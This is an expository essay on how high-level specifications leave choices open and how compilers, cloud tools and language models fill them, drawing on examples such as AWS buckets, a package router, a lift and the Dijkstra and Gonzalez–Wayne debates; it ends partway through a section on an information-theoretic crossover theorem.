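# High-level specification of automated systems: what it can leave out, and how deterministic tools and language models fill in the rest

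## What a specification fixes and what it leaves open

A specification states what someone wants from a thing that does not exist yet, such as a program, a machine part or a computer system. A high-level specification describes the result in broad terms and leaves many decisions to the person or system that carries it out. People used to make most of those decisions, but automated systems now make a growing share.

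A translator is a system that turns a higher-level description into a lower-level one. Many translators follow fixed rules. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software plans how a machine tool will cut a part, and Terraform sets up cloud servers and networks from text files. A language model instead generates text or code by choosing each next token (a word or piece of a word) from a learned probability distribution. It accepts requests in everyday language and supplies details they leave out.

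A colleague would immediately understand a request for "an aluminium bracket with a pocket and two holes" or "a private place to store customer invoices", but neither request has enough detail to work from.

The specification doesn't give the bracket's length, width or thickness, or the aluminium alloy. The pocket, a recess cut into the metal, needs a depth and a corner radius. The holes need positions and diameters, and they could go right through or stop partway, with or without a thread. Someone also has to set the tolerances (how far each dimension may stray from its nominal value) and the surface finish. The machinist then chooses how to clamp the block, which cutter to use, and in what order and at what speed to cut.

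On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, the invoices would probably go into a bucket, a named container for files. AWS's *Creating a general purpose bucket* lists the main settings: the name, the Region (the geographic area where AWS stores the files), public access, the type of encryption, whether to keep old versions of files, and whether to lock files against deletion. AWS's *Security best practices for Amazon S3* also covers who may read and write files, whether to log each request, and whether to copy everything to a second Region.

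AWS supplies defaults for several of these. New buckets block public access and encrypt their contents but do not keep old versions, though the owner can turn versioning on later. If a program creates a bucket through AWS's software libraries without naming a Region, AWS puts it in US East (N. Virginia). Nobody can change a bucket's name, owner or Region after creation, so a bucket placed in the default Region stays there.

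### Intent, specification and implementation

Intent is what a person wants, including what they have not said and may not yet have thought of. A specification is their statement of that intent. An implementation is one concrete result, such as a program, a machined bracket, or a running bucket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* draws much the same distinctions. In its account, a system is correct when it complies with its specification, and the specification is judged against the intent.

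The bracket may therefore not match the drawing, or the drawing may not match what the customer needed. An inspector with a gauge can find the first kind of error. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority to consult about the second.

Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, describes writing a program to align formulas as their author intended in *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?*, published in Communications of the ACM. Nobody can specify an author's intention precisely, so Lamport wrote six alignment rules and implemented those. He concedes that the program does not always do the right thing, because the right thing is subjective, but the six rules were much easier to understand and debug than 850 lines of code.

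### A specification as a set

*Reading 7* (2015), from MIT's course on software construction, represents each possible implementation as a point in a space. A specification defines a region of that space containing exactly the implementations that satisfy it.

The course's example is a function that finds a value in a list and returns its position. One version searches from the front and another from the back. Given the list 7, 3, 7 and the value 7, the first returns position 0 and the second returns position 2, counting from zero. Both satisfy a specification that accepts any position where the value occurs, but only the first satisfies one that requires the lowest position.

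In symbols, let M be the set of all possible implementations, and let C be the collection of stated requirements. Each requirement c is a test, with c(y) = 1 if implementation y passes and c(y) = 0 if it fails. The specification then corresponds to the set

S = { y ∈ M : c(y) = 1 for every c in C }.

Refining a specification means adding decisions so that fewer implementations satisfy it. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of implementations that satisfy two specifications, the second refines the first when S₂ ⊆ S₁. Any implementation that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so a workshop can add detail to a customer's request without contradicting it.

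The invoice store illustrates this narrowing. To keep the count small, suppose that buckets differ in only four ways: Region (one in the United States or one in the European Union), public access (blocked or allowed), encryption (the three types AWS offers when a customer sets up a bucket), and version history. A bucket can keep no old versions, keep them, or keep them under a lock that prevents deletion. A lock without versions is impossible because AWS switches versioning on with the lock. These options give 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible buckets.

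| Sentence in the request | What it rules out | Buckets left |
|---|---|---|
| "A place to store customer invoices" | Nothing yet | 36 |
| "It must be private" | Public access | 18 |
| "Keep the files in the EU" | The US Region | 9 |
| "If someone overwrites an invoice, keep the old copy" | Buckets without versioning | 6 |
| "Nobody may delete an invoice before its time is up" | Buckets without a lock | 3 |
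| "Encrypt with a key that we control" | Encryption with keys that AWS manages for the bucket | 2 |

The order of the sentences affects what each one contributes. If the customer had asked for the lock first, the sentence about old copies would have excluded nothing. Adding words can also enlarge the set of implementations that pass. For example, "you may assume that nobody uploads the same invoice twice" makes the job easier, so more implementations pass. Under MIT's rule, a specification becomes stronger, and its region smaller, when it demands more of the result or assumes less about the input.

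Two buckets remain in the toy count, and a real request would leave far more, since the customer has still not said who may read the invoices or when an invoice's "time is up". Setting that time is an expert decision, a choice that requires knowledge of the lower level and affects whether the result meets the intent. The Malta Tax and Customs Administration's *VAT Records* gives a six-year period for keeping records, but requires a business that sells goods to consumers in other EU countries to keep them electronically for ten years. A shop owner who has just begun to ship abroad may not know that the period has changed.

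*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, a newsletter essay, calls a specification sufficient when the customer would accept any implementation of it made in good faith. Its example is a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. The customer adds that it should be a text box on a website, which excludes phone apps and command-line scripts but leaves the programmer free to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. Over a hundred miles, the first two differ by a kilometre. The good-faith condition is needed because a converter that also mines cryptocurrency would satisfy every stated requirement, and no customer thinks to forbid it. If A is the set of results the customer would accept, and S is the set that satisfies the specification, excluding those made in bad faith, then the specification is sufficient when S ⊆ A.

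One good result from a language model shows only that one member of S lies in A. The next programmer, or the next run of the same model, may pick a member outside A. The essay is therefore also too generous when it treats a customer who is happy with whatever the model produces as having written a sufficient specification.

### Levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is a way of describing a system by including some of its features and omitting others. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a phone app that filters out nuisance calls. Here are three possible descriptions of it:

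1. The app stops annoying calls from call centres.
2. The app keeps a list of call-centre numbers, updates it every few days, checks each incoming call against it, and blocks the call if the number is there.
3. The program loads the list into a table, rewrites each incoming number in international format, looks it up, and returns "block" or "allow" to the phone's call manager.

All three describe the same app. The second includes decisions that the first leaves out, such as letting calls through from a call centre that isn't on the list. The third deals with number formats, which the first two leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that some lower level must handle any detail that a higher one ignores. For example, a programmer doesn't need to know where a variable is stored in memory, but the underlying software has to put it somewhere.

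Whether a description is complete also depends on the level. The instruction x = 1 + 2 fixes the value of x but does not specify the circuits that do the addition. Similarly, a finished drawing of the bracket meets the customer's request and is also a specification for the machinist.

Pavel Panchekha, who works on formal specifications for web page layouts, argues that most programs have many specifications at different levels. His example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A program can compute it with a simple loop or with a faster method based on matrices. Both programs satisfy the same overall specification, so a maintainer cannot use it to check whether the matrix multiplication inside the second program is right, and the multiplication needs its own specification.

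Low-level requirements can also be easier to state precisely than high-level ones. Panchekha describes a University of Washington project to verify the software of a neutron therapy machine. It is possible to prove that the beam turns on and off when it should, but not that the machine cures cancer. The claim that a correctly timed beam helps the patient rests on medical judgement and lies outside the proof.

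### Three kinds of gap

A gap is a choice that the specification leaves open. Lamport advises describing the important aspects of a thing and omitting the unimportant ones. If people always managed that, every gap would be harmless, but in practice they leave things out for at least three reasons.

The first is indifference, where the person would accept any of the options. Someone who wants a bucket may not care which random characters end its name. The second is delegation, where the person has no particular answer in mind but expects a competent one. A customer who leaves the choice of alloy to the workshop would still object to one that cracks. The third is an unstated preference, a requirement that the person holds, or will turn out to hold, but has not expressed. For example, the owner may have taken for granted that the invoices must stay in the EU.

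These distinctions come from the "ladder of specification" in *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), a paper on when formal languages work better than natural language. The ladder starts with overspecification, where the speaker says more than necessary ("a cat, not a dog"), followed by full specification, where every relevant detail is explicit, as in program code. The next rung is pragmatic underspecification, where the speaker relies on the listener to work out the rest. This includes delegation, clear intentions that the speaker expects context to convey, and latent preferences that the speaker discovers only through feedback. The last rung is indifference.

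The practical difference is in which outputs count as failures. Wagner and colleagues define a task by two sets of requirements, the explicit ones in the text and the implicit ones that the person expects without stating them. An acceptable output meets both. If the person is indifferent to a choice the text leaves open, no implicit requirement applies to that choice, and any option is acceptable. If the person has delegated the choice or has an unstated preference, an output can meet every explicit requirement and still be wrong.

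Their tests return only pass or fail, but many preferences are milder than a requirement. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) describes someone who asks an image generator for a picture of a robot and mildly prefers one colour, but not enough to spend time saying so. The same person might accept an email slightly worse than one they would write themselves because getting it takes almost no effort. Such preferences fall between indifference and an unstated requirement, and it is sensible to save time by leaving them out.

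Latent preferences are harder to handle because asking a question may not reveal them. *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a writing tool, cites Slovic's argument that people often construct preferences from the options in front of them. A writer may realise that a message should be less deferential only after seeing a control for deference. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes such preferences in a test where a language model shops or books travel for a simulated customer. One customer wants running shoes but doesn't know about carbon-fibre plates until the model mentions a shoe that has them.

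In the shopping test, models averaged 0.71 to 0.84 out of 1 at satisfying preferences that the customer already held but had not mentioned, and 0.09 to 0.30 for preferences that formed only when the customer saw an option. The low scores partly reflect the rules of the test, because the simulated customer reveals such a preference only if the model happens to raise the exact feature. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The travel results were less stark, with most models doing about as well on these preferences as on requests that no available option could meet.

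### Why the words do not show which kind it is

The request "a private place to store customer invoices" does not specify a Region. A student testing an app with invented invoices could write it and not care which Region is used. A manager could write it to a trusted cloud engineer and mean "you decide". A business owner whose contracts promise storage in the EU could also write it, as could one who will care about location only after a customer asks where the files are. All four requests have the same wording and explicit requirements, and differ only in their implicit requirements.

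Even a request that seems complete can have this problem. Lahiri gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. The person who wrote the instruction probably had one reading in mind and never noticed the other.

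Context makes a good guess more likely. An engineer who knows that the company sells only in Germany will suspect that the Region matters, and can ask. But writers do not always notice what they have left out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the standing instructions that developers write for language-model applications. One of their examples is a travel adviser whose instructions cover tone and personalisation but not visa requirements. Developers may omit such things because they do not care about them, but Yang and colleagues think it at least as likely that developers do not notice the omission until something goes wrong. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the visa example, since few developers of a travel adviser would want its users turned away at a border.

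### Deterministic and faithful

Determinism and faithfulness are easy to confuse in a translator. A translator is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same complete input. It is faithful if every output keeps the meaning of the input.

Neither determinism nor faithfulness to a specification implies the other. A miles-to-kilometers converter that multiplies by 1.5 is deterministic but gives wrong distances. A search function in an example from MIT randomly starts from the front or the back of a list. Searching for 7 in the list 7, 3, 7, it may return 0 on one run and 2 on the next, and both answers satisfy a specification that allows any matching position. Compiler correctness is about faithfulness, so any comparison between compilers and language models has to distinguish the two properties.

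## Why choices at lower levels change what was wanted above

Many of the choices that a specification leaves open really are details, but some that look like details turn out to be expert decisions.

### A detail that can stay hidden

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, shows that leaving choices open can work well. Suppose a company keeps its customers, invoices and payments in three tables, and an accountant asks for every payment from customers in Malta. The query describes which rows belong in the answer, but not the order in which to combine, or join, the tables. The database engine chooses that order when it plans how to run the query.

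Say the company has 10,000 customers, 20 of them in Malta, and that each customer has 100 invoices with one payment each. One plan matches all million invoices with their payments, then throws away everything from outside Malta. Another starts with the 20 Maltese customers, finds their 2,000 invoices, and looks up the 2,000 payments. Both return the same rows, because ordinary joins obey two laws familiar from multiplication. Writing ⋈ for a join,

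A ⋈ B = B ⋈ A and (A ⋈ B) ⋈ C = A ⋈ (B ⋈ C).

The accountant can therefore ignore join order without knowing anything about it. (Outer joins, which also keep rows that have no match, do not always obey these laws, so the engine has to know which reorderings are safe.)

The first plan still handles 500 times as many intermediate rows. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, an essay that proposes SQL as a model for generating software from precise specifications, concedes that expert users spend a great deal of time on this problem. They add indexes, data structures that speed up lookups, or read the engine's plan to find the slow step. SQL queries rarely include a time limit, so the engine usually has no stated target. The delay may not matter for a monthly report, but a correct answer that takes a minute to arrive is useless on a web page.

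In a 2002 essay, *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, the software developer Joel Spolsky generalised from such cases that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree, meaning that their users sometimes have to know about the things the abstraction was supposed to hide. In one of his examples, some database engines ran much faster when a query specified a = b, b = c and a = c than when it specified only the first two, although the third follows from them. Another example is TCP, which provides reliable delivery over an unreliable network by resending whatever gets lost, but resending does not help if the cable has been cut.

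Spolsky concluded that abstractions save time working but not time learning, because somebody must understand the lower level when an abstraction leaks. But his law that all non-trivial abstractions leak "to some degree" is almost impossible to refute, and it gives no way to tell which leaks matter. If a database query takes three milliseconds instead of two, for example, the abstraction has leaked, but nobody needs to study query planning as a result.

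### When the implementation changes the specification

A slow query plan still returns the right rows, but other lower-level choices change what the system does. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, argued against the view that people should finish a specification before they start to implement it. They gave two reasons. First, the available technology may force a change. For example, a programmer who stores a stack (a list from which the newest item is always removed first) in an array may give it a maximum depth that nobody asked for. Second, an implementation can suggest additions. A programmer who builds an editor's search command on an existing pattern matcher may find that the matcher already handles wild cards, and add them to the specification.

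Swartout and Balzer illustrated both points with the controller for a package router, a machine that sorts packages into bins. *Modeling a Package Router*, by Börger and Raschke, describes how the machine works. An entry station reads the destination code on each package and releases the package into a branching series of pipes and two-position switches. As the package slides down, the controller sets each switch to send it the right way. A switch may flip only when it is empty. Packages slide at different speeds, so a fast one can catch up with a slow one bound for a different bin. If the fast package reaches a switch before the slow one has left, the switch cannot flip and the fast package goes the wrong way.

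A customer who asks for a package sorter presumably wants the packages in the right bins. Sliding packages and two-position switches make that impossible to guarantee, so the requirements allow misrouting as long as it is reported. This concession goes too far because, as Börger and Raschke point out, a router could misroute every package and still satisfy the requirements.

Their remedy is to hold a package back at the entry station whenever its destination differs from that of the package before it. The length of the delay depends on the packages. Suppose a slow package takes up to T seconds to get clear of a switch, and a fast one can reach the same switch in t seconds. If the station releases the fast package d seconds after the slow one, the switch has time to flip only when

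d + t > T, or d > T − t.

The condition must hold at every switch where the packages' routes might diverge. If T is 9 seconds and t is 5, the station has to wait more than 4 seconds, so it releases fewer than 900 packages an hour when the destinations keep alternating. A customer who needs 1,500 an hour has to choose between speed and accuracy. This trade-off arises only after someone has chosen the mechanism, and resolving it requires knowing how fast real packages slide. As Börger and Raschke write, software alone cannot solve the problem.

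### Why the specification is never finished first

*A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) argues that customers can never fully specify a system at the start, however hard they think. The people who commission software do not know exactly what they want, and cannot tell the designers everything they do know. Even if they could, many of the relevant facts emerge only during implementation, and some of them overturn earlier decisions. There are also too many details for anyone to keep in mind at once, and the outside world changes while the work goes on. Parnas and Clements doubted that anyone would ever derive a system from its requirements in the way that a published proof derives a theorem from axioms. They wrote that textbook examples look like that because their authors have polished them.

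They nevertheless recommended producing the documents that a perfectly rational process would have produced, which is why the paper's subtitle refers to faking it. Designers who lack a piece of information note the gap where the information belongs and carry on, expecting that part to change. When they find a mistake, they correct the document that contains it and every later document that depends on it. They also record the alternatives they rejected and why.

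One purpose of writing a requirements document is to keep programmers from deciding requirements by accident, since they often do not know the field the system is for. For example, according to Parnas and Clements, most requirements documents omit what a system should do when it can do only part of what is asked, which leaves the decision to a programmer. Their evidence that the method works comes from a single project, the software for the A-7E aircraft. Its testers and maintainers were still using the requirements document, which Parnas had helped write, years after the software entered service.

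In Communications of the ACM, Leslie Lamport gives a better reason to specify early. He had to adapt a standard algorithm for finding the connected parts of a graph. The changes looked simple, but getting them right in the specification language TLA+ took him a full day, and he was not sure that ordinary debugging of the Java program would have found all the errors. Those mistakes were in the algorithm, so working on the algorithm could expose them, but a day spent on the package router's algorithm would not have revealed how fast a cardboard box slides down a pipe.

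### Assumptions about the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson made this dependence on outside facts precise in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Zave describes the framework as a way to determine exactly what it means to complete the work on requirements. It separates three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, describes what should become true in the world.
- The specification, S, describes how the machine should behave at its boundary with the world, using only things that it can sense or control.
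- The domain assumptions, W, describe what is true of the world regardless of what the machine does.

The specification is adequate when

W, S ⊢ R.

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S together, without any further facts about the world.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the example of a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the software has no direct access to the car's position. It can only control the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The specification is to run the motor upwards and switch it off when the sensor at the right floor comes on. Two facts about the equipment make this work. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. It therefore comes to rest at

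−8.25 + 8 = −0.25,

a quarter of an inch below the floor. If passengers can tolerate half an inch, the requirement holds.

Now suppose a mechanic fits a stronger brake, which stops the car in 6 inches. The software still switches off the motor at the right moment, so S holds and the software passes every test against its specification. But the car stops at −8.25 + 6 = −2.25 inches, and passengers trip on the step. The assumption about stopping distance is no longer true, so R fails. The mechanic probably regarded the stopping distance as a detail of the brake, and may not have known that the software depended on it.

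Some requirements cannot be met with the existing equipment, however carefully someone words the specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Conventional lifts cannot detect which passenger pressed a button or which one has just left, so the customer would need different equipment.

An assumption of this kind proved wrong at Warsaw in September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in a thunderstorm. The textbook section *11.2 Reliability requirements*, from O'Reilly, recounts that the computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds after landing. A safety feature also blocked reverse thrust, which slows a plane on the ground but is catastrophic in the air. The plane ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire, and two of the 70 people aboard died. The inquiry found that the braking software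 had operated according to its specification.

*Accident Details* traces the delay in reverse thrust to a very light touchdown, which did not compress the left landing gear enough for the computer to register a landing. In simplified form, S was "allow reverse thrust once the landing gear is compressed", and W was "a plane on the runway compresses its landing gear". W was false for several seconds. The accident also happened partly because the crew did not know that the wind had changed or that the runway drained poorly.

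Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach students to decide whether the system should guard against the failure of each assumption, given how likely that failure is and how much harm it would do. For example, traffic lights that never show green in both directions prevent collisions only if drivers obey them. Steel walls that rise on red would remove the need for that assumption, at some expense. A backup battery that keeps the lights flashing red in every direction during a power cut is a more reasonable precaution, though designers may do without one where power cuts are rare. Designers can make these decisions only about assumptions that somebody has noticed.

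### How a correct program can give away a secret

A specification can also fail to serve its purpose even when every assumption about the world is true. For example, a program might hold a secret bit h, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and have to publish a bit l. Its specification is "output any bit".

The specification's writer intends the program to pick l by a coin toss. Someone who sees l = 1 should then still give h = 1 a probability of one half. But a program that sets l to h also satisfies the specification, since h is a bit, and anyone who knows how that program works can read the secret from l.

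The copying program is a legitimate refinement because, for each value of h, it narrows the outputs the specification allows from {0, 1} to {h}. But the secrecy depended on both outputs remaining possible, and refinement can remove one of them. Even a well-meaning programmer who has been told that any bit will do might return whatever was last stored in some memory location, and that could be h.

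Checking runs one at a time cannot reveal the problem. A run with h = 1 and l = 1 could equally have come from the coin toss. The requirement has to compare what the program does for different secrets, for example by demanding that the same outputs be possible when h = 0 as when h = 1. This excludes the copying program, but not one that publishes h 99 times out of 100 and the opposite bit otherwise. Both outputs remain possible, yet a reader who sees a 1 can be 99% sure that the secret is 1. A sufficient condition for this example is

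P(l = 1 | h = 0) = P(l = 1 | h = 1).

The coin toss satisfies it, and so does a program that always outputs 0.

Jeremy Jacob described this conflict, known as the refinement paradox, in 1989. In 1995, Bill Roscoe proposed that what an outside observer sees should be deterministic, so that later refinements have no open choice through which to leak a secret. *Preserving Secrecy Under Refinement* (Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, 2006) instead defines a stricter form of refinement that must also keep secrets hidden from the observer. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gives a general account of requirements on sets of runs. Ordinary refinement preserves any requirement that can be checked on each run separately, but it can break some that compare runs.

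For ordinary software, *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* recommends a solution close to Roscoe's, which is to fully specify the behaviour visible from outside and leave the rest open. For instance, a memory allocator may place data at any address if the code above it never reveals the addresses.

### What experts know but cannot list

A customer who lacks knowledge of the lower level can't make up for it by asking an expert to write down all the rules in advance, because experts can't put everything they know into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Such knowledge is now called tacit knowledge.

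Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall turns the handlebars towards that side, and the curve keeps the bicycle up. For a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and memorising it would not teach anyone to ride.

Even experts who can explain themselves well have trouble with the number of exceptions. Jackson observes that unlimited considerations may bear on a statement about the everyday world. Airline staff use the word "flight" all day without trouble, but the designer of an airline's software has to decide whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and whether one flight can become two legs flown by different planes. An experienced employee could probably settle each question as it came up, but few would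 think to list them all beforehand, just as a machinist may not think to mention vibration until a particular cut causes it.

However, people can often recognise a mistake without being able to state the rule it breaks. Parnas and Clements found that users are rarely equipped to write a requirements document, so they had developers write a draft for the users to review. But *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, concludes that checking whether requirements are consistent, complete and feasible depends heavily on understanding the field. The draft also has to show reviewers the choice being made. A building manager who reads "switch off the motor when the sensor comes on" has no reason to object, because the sentence doesn't mention stopping distance.

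### Why layers usually work

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon offered an explanation for why people can ignore the lower levels at all, despite the many ways to fail. Many complex systems are nearly decomposable, which means that the interactions within each part are much stronger than the interactions between parts.

Simon gives the example of a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Its rooms are well insulated from each other, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, which all start at different temperatures. Temperatures within a room soon even out, almost regardless of what is happening in the other rooms. Differences between rooms then even out much more slowly, and you can predict how from the average temperature of each room alone.

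Suppose that temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every hour, and differences between rooms halve every 48 hours. After eight hours, the differences between cubicles have shrunk to 1/256 of their original size, or about 0.4%, while the differences between rooms are still at 2^(−8/48), or about 89%. By then, a description of the building that gives only room temperatures loses almost no information by leaving out the cubicles.

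Engineers can create this kind of separation on purpose. Jackson points out that computer designers have taken great care to make the machine behave as its programming manual describes, so a programmer can rely on the manual and ignore the physics underneath. Nobody has made wet runways or cardboard boxes conform to a description in this way, so layering is more dependable inside a computer than where the computer interacts with the physical world.

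Simon's argument explains why boundaries between levels often hold, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one will. One stopping distance is almost the only connection between the lift's software and its brake.

### When a choice can stay open

The idea of a sufficient specification, where the customer would accept any result made in good faith, also applies to a single choice. Zave and Jackson's condition adds the facts about the world. Let X be the set of options. For each option x, let Sₓ be the specification with that choice added, and let Wₓ be the facts about the world if someone takes it. The choice is safe to leave open when

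Wₓ, Sₓ ⊢ R for every x in X.

R has to include everything that matters, such as time limits, cost, and what outsiders may learn. Join order passes the test if R covers only which rows come back, but may fail if R also requires the answer within a second. The lift's brake fails the test because changing the brake changes W. The secret bit fails once R includes secrecy.

Few people will ever prove such a condition for a whole system. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* suggests an informal substitute, in which a company imagines letting its biggest competitor write any program that meets the specification. The competitor would publish the secret bit, misroute every package and pick the slowest query plan. This is a good standard for security, but too strict for work where the customer can count on good faith. Even then, a competent workshop may make a bracket that is too weak if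 only the customer knows how much weight it must hold.

It also matters how hard a choice is to reverse. A database administrator can add an index after the first complaint about speed, but nobody can move an AWS bucket to another Region once it exists. It makes sense for experts to spend their limited time on the choices that are hard to reverse.

The hard part of the test is listing the options and their effects, because this requires knowledge of the lower level that the specification's writer may lack. When nobody available knows both levels, a modest rule from Parnas and Clements still helps. They recommend marking the missing decision in the document so that readers can see that no one has made it yet.

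## Natural language, formal language and the cost of precision

A formal language, such as Python or algebraic notation, has fixed rules about which texts are valid and what each one means. English has no such rules, and most people find it far easier to use, so instructing computers in English is appealing. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against doing so in a short note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (EWD667, 1979). By 2026, language models were writing working programs from English requests, and programmers were arguing about the idea again.

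### Dijkstra's objection

Early programmers wrote machine code, which has almost no redundancy, so a slip could easily turn one valid program into another that did something else. Dijkstra thought high-level languages were a significant improvement because many slips break the language's rules, so the programmer gets an error message instead of a wrong answer.

Formal rules also let people reason without keeping the whole meaning in mind. Take the puzzle "a number and a third of it make 16". In symbols,

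x + x/3 = 16, so 4x = 48, so x = 12.

Each step follows a rule that works whatever x stands for. Dijkstra wrote that such notation lets schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

In his view, the ease of natural language is largely the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". For example, a shop might give its staff two reasonable-sounding rules: post every order the day after it comes in, and never post anything at a weekend. If a is the day an order arrives and p the day it goes out, the rules are p = a + 1 and p ∉ {Saturday, Sunday}. A program that tries all seven values of a will find that orders from Friday and Saturday can never go out. The notation exposes the contradiction, but the shop still has to decide whether to post those orders early or late. A mistake that contradicts nothing else, such as the wrong postage rate, would go unnoticed in either language.

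Dijkstra also doubted that English would save work. Giving the machine more to do doesn't necessarily leave less for the person, he argued, because communicating across the boundary between them is work too, and a badly chosen boundary can leave both with more to do. The shop owner who gives the rule in English still has to decide what happens on Fridays, and also has to find out how the machine interpreted the sentence.

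His historical evidence is weaker. He claimed that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that progress came with the symbols of Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. But much else changed over those centuries, and mathematicians still write much of every proof in prose.

Dijkstra ended by guessing that machines programmable in people's native tongues would be as difficult to make as to use. People have since made them. In *VeriContest* (2026), a test based on programming competitions, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct programs for 95.43% of the problems from their English descriptions. But competition problems are unusually precise, because their writers have already worked out the details. The result therefore addresses Dijkstra's doubt about making such machines but not his doubt about using them, since a person still has to write the precise English.

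### Whether a detailed specification is already code

Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the blog Haskell for all, applied Dijkstra's argument to coding agents in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). The post, which expands on a comic strip with the same message, argues against the belief that people can now write a specification document instead of a program, and that the document will be simpler.

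The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that hands out tasks to coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for it and suggested that users ask an agent to build Symphony from that document in any programming language. Gonzalez found that much of the document is code in thin disguise. It lists the fields of a database record one by one, with their types. It contains whole procedures in pseudocode. It also gives the delay before the program retries a failed task, in milliseconds, as

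delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), 300,000).

The delay is 10 seconds for the first attempt, 20 for the second, and five minutes from the sixth onwards. "Wait longer after each failure, within reason" would have been easier to write, but then the agent would have had to choose the numbers.

Even this document was not enough for the coding agent Claude Code to build a working version of Symphony in Haskell. Gonzalez had to prompt it to fix several bugs, after which the program ran without error messages but made no progress on a sample task, which was to create an empty code repository. Gonzalez's other example is YAML, a format for configuration files. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a set of conformance tests, yet most of the software that reads it doesn't conform fully.

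Gonzalez also rejects the idea that writing a specification first makes people think harder, arguing that teams under pressure to deliver quickly will rush the specification too. Gonzalez advises anyone whose main aim is speed to write the code directly.

The Symphony trial is one attempt, by one person, with a model from early 2026, so it is weak evidence about what agents can do in general. Gonzalez notes that the specification is already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own Elixir version of the program, but if it had worked, it would still have made five-sixths of the text unnecessary. YAML is an odd example for an argument that detailed specifications are code, since nobody can run the YAML specification. Programmers have to implement it, and they make different mistakes.

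Hillel Wayne's newsletter essay *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* responds to the comic, though not to Gonzalez. Wayne argues that a specification is not code if more than one program satisfies it, because code is a single program. The specification is still sufficient if its author would accept any of those programs. Wayne adds that researchers were generating programs automatically from specifications before language models existed, although in 2019 the results were still small functions.

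Wayne nonetheless agrees with the comic that programmers will keep their jobs. Precise specifications usually need a formal language, and the most common kind is a test suite. Getting non-programmers to write these well seems impossible to Wayne, who cites Cucumber, a tool meant to let business people write formal specifications, as a failed attempt.

Each side is right about part of the converter. A tourist might accept any program that multiplies by roughly 1.6. A marathon organiser would not, because 26.2 miles comes to 41.92 km with a factor of 1.6 and 42.16 km with 1.609, a difference of about 240 metres. The organiser therefore adds that kilometres = 1.609344 × miles. That line is effectively code, and no vaguer sentence would specify the same conversion, as Gonzalez would expect. But the organiser still doesn't care which web framework the programmer uses, or whether the answer appears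 in a box or a pop-up. The specification is exact only about the conversion, so many different programs satisfy it, as Wayne would expect.

Gonzalez's argument is therefore about the effort of specifying each detail that matters, while Wayne's is about the details that don't matter. Neither argument includes a way to work out how much of a task consists of each kind of detail, or when writing the code takes less effort than describing it in English.

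### The crossover theorem

Wagner and colleagues, whose ladder of specification separates indifference from unstated preferences, tried to answer that question with information theory. Their position paper, a format for arguments rather than new experiments, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They measure the cost of a description by its length in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

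If the 36 possible buckets for storing invoices are equally likely, picking out one takes log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits. A customer who would accept either of two buckets needs to convey only log₂(36/2) ≈ 4.17 bits.

The theorem uses four quantities:

- H is the entropy of the output, the average number of bits needed to pick out one exact result. For the buckets, H is 5.17.
- σ is the specificity of the task, the number of bits that the result must share with the one the person has in mind to be acceptable. It runs from 0, when anything will do, to H, when only one exact result will do. For the customer with two acceptable buckets, σ is 4.17.
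- Δ is the translation gap, the extra length that comes from using a general-purpose language for a specialised subject.
- R is the redundancy of the formal language, the number of bits by which its average text exceeds H.

The translation gap needs an example. Suppose that a workshop's customers order four surface finishes equally often. The most efficient code gives each finish a name two bits long. But suppose that the same four words turn up in everyday English in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An efficient everyday language gives common things short names, so the names are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long. The workshop's customers use all four equally, and their average is 2.25 bits. The gap is 0.25 bits. In general, if p(y) is the probability of result y in the specialised subject and q(y) is its probability in everyday language,

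Δ = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible results. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match.

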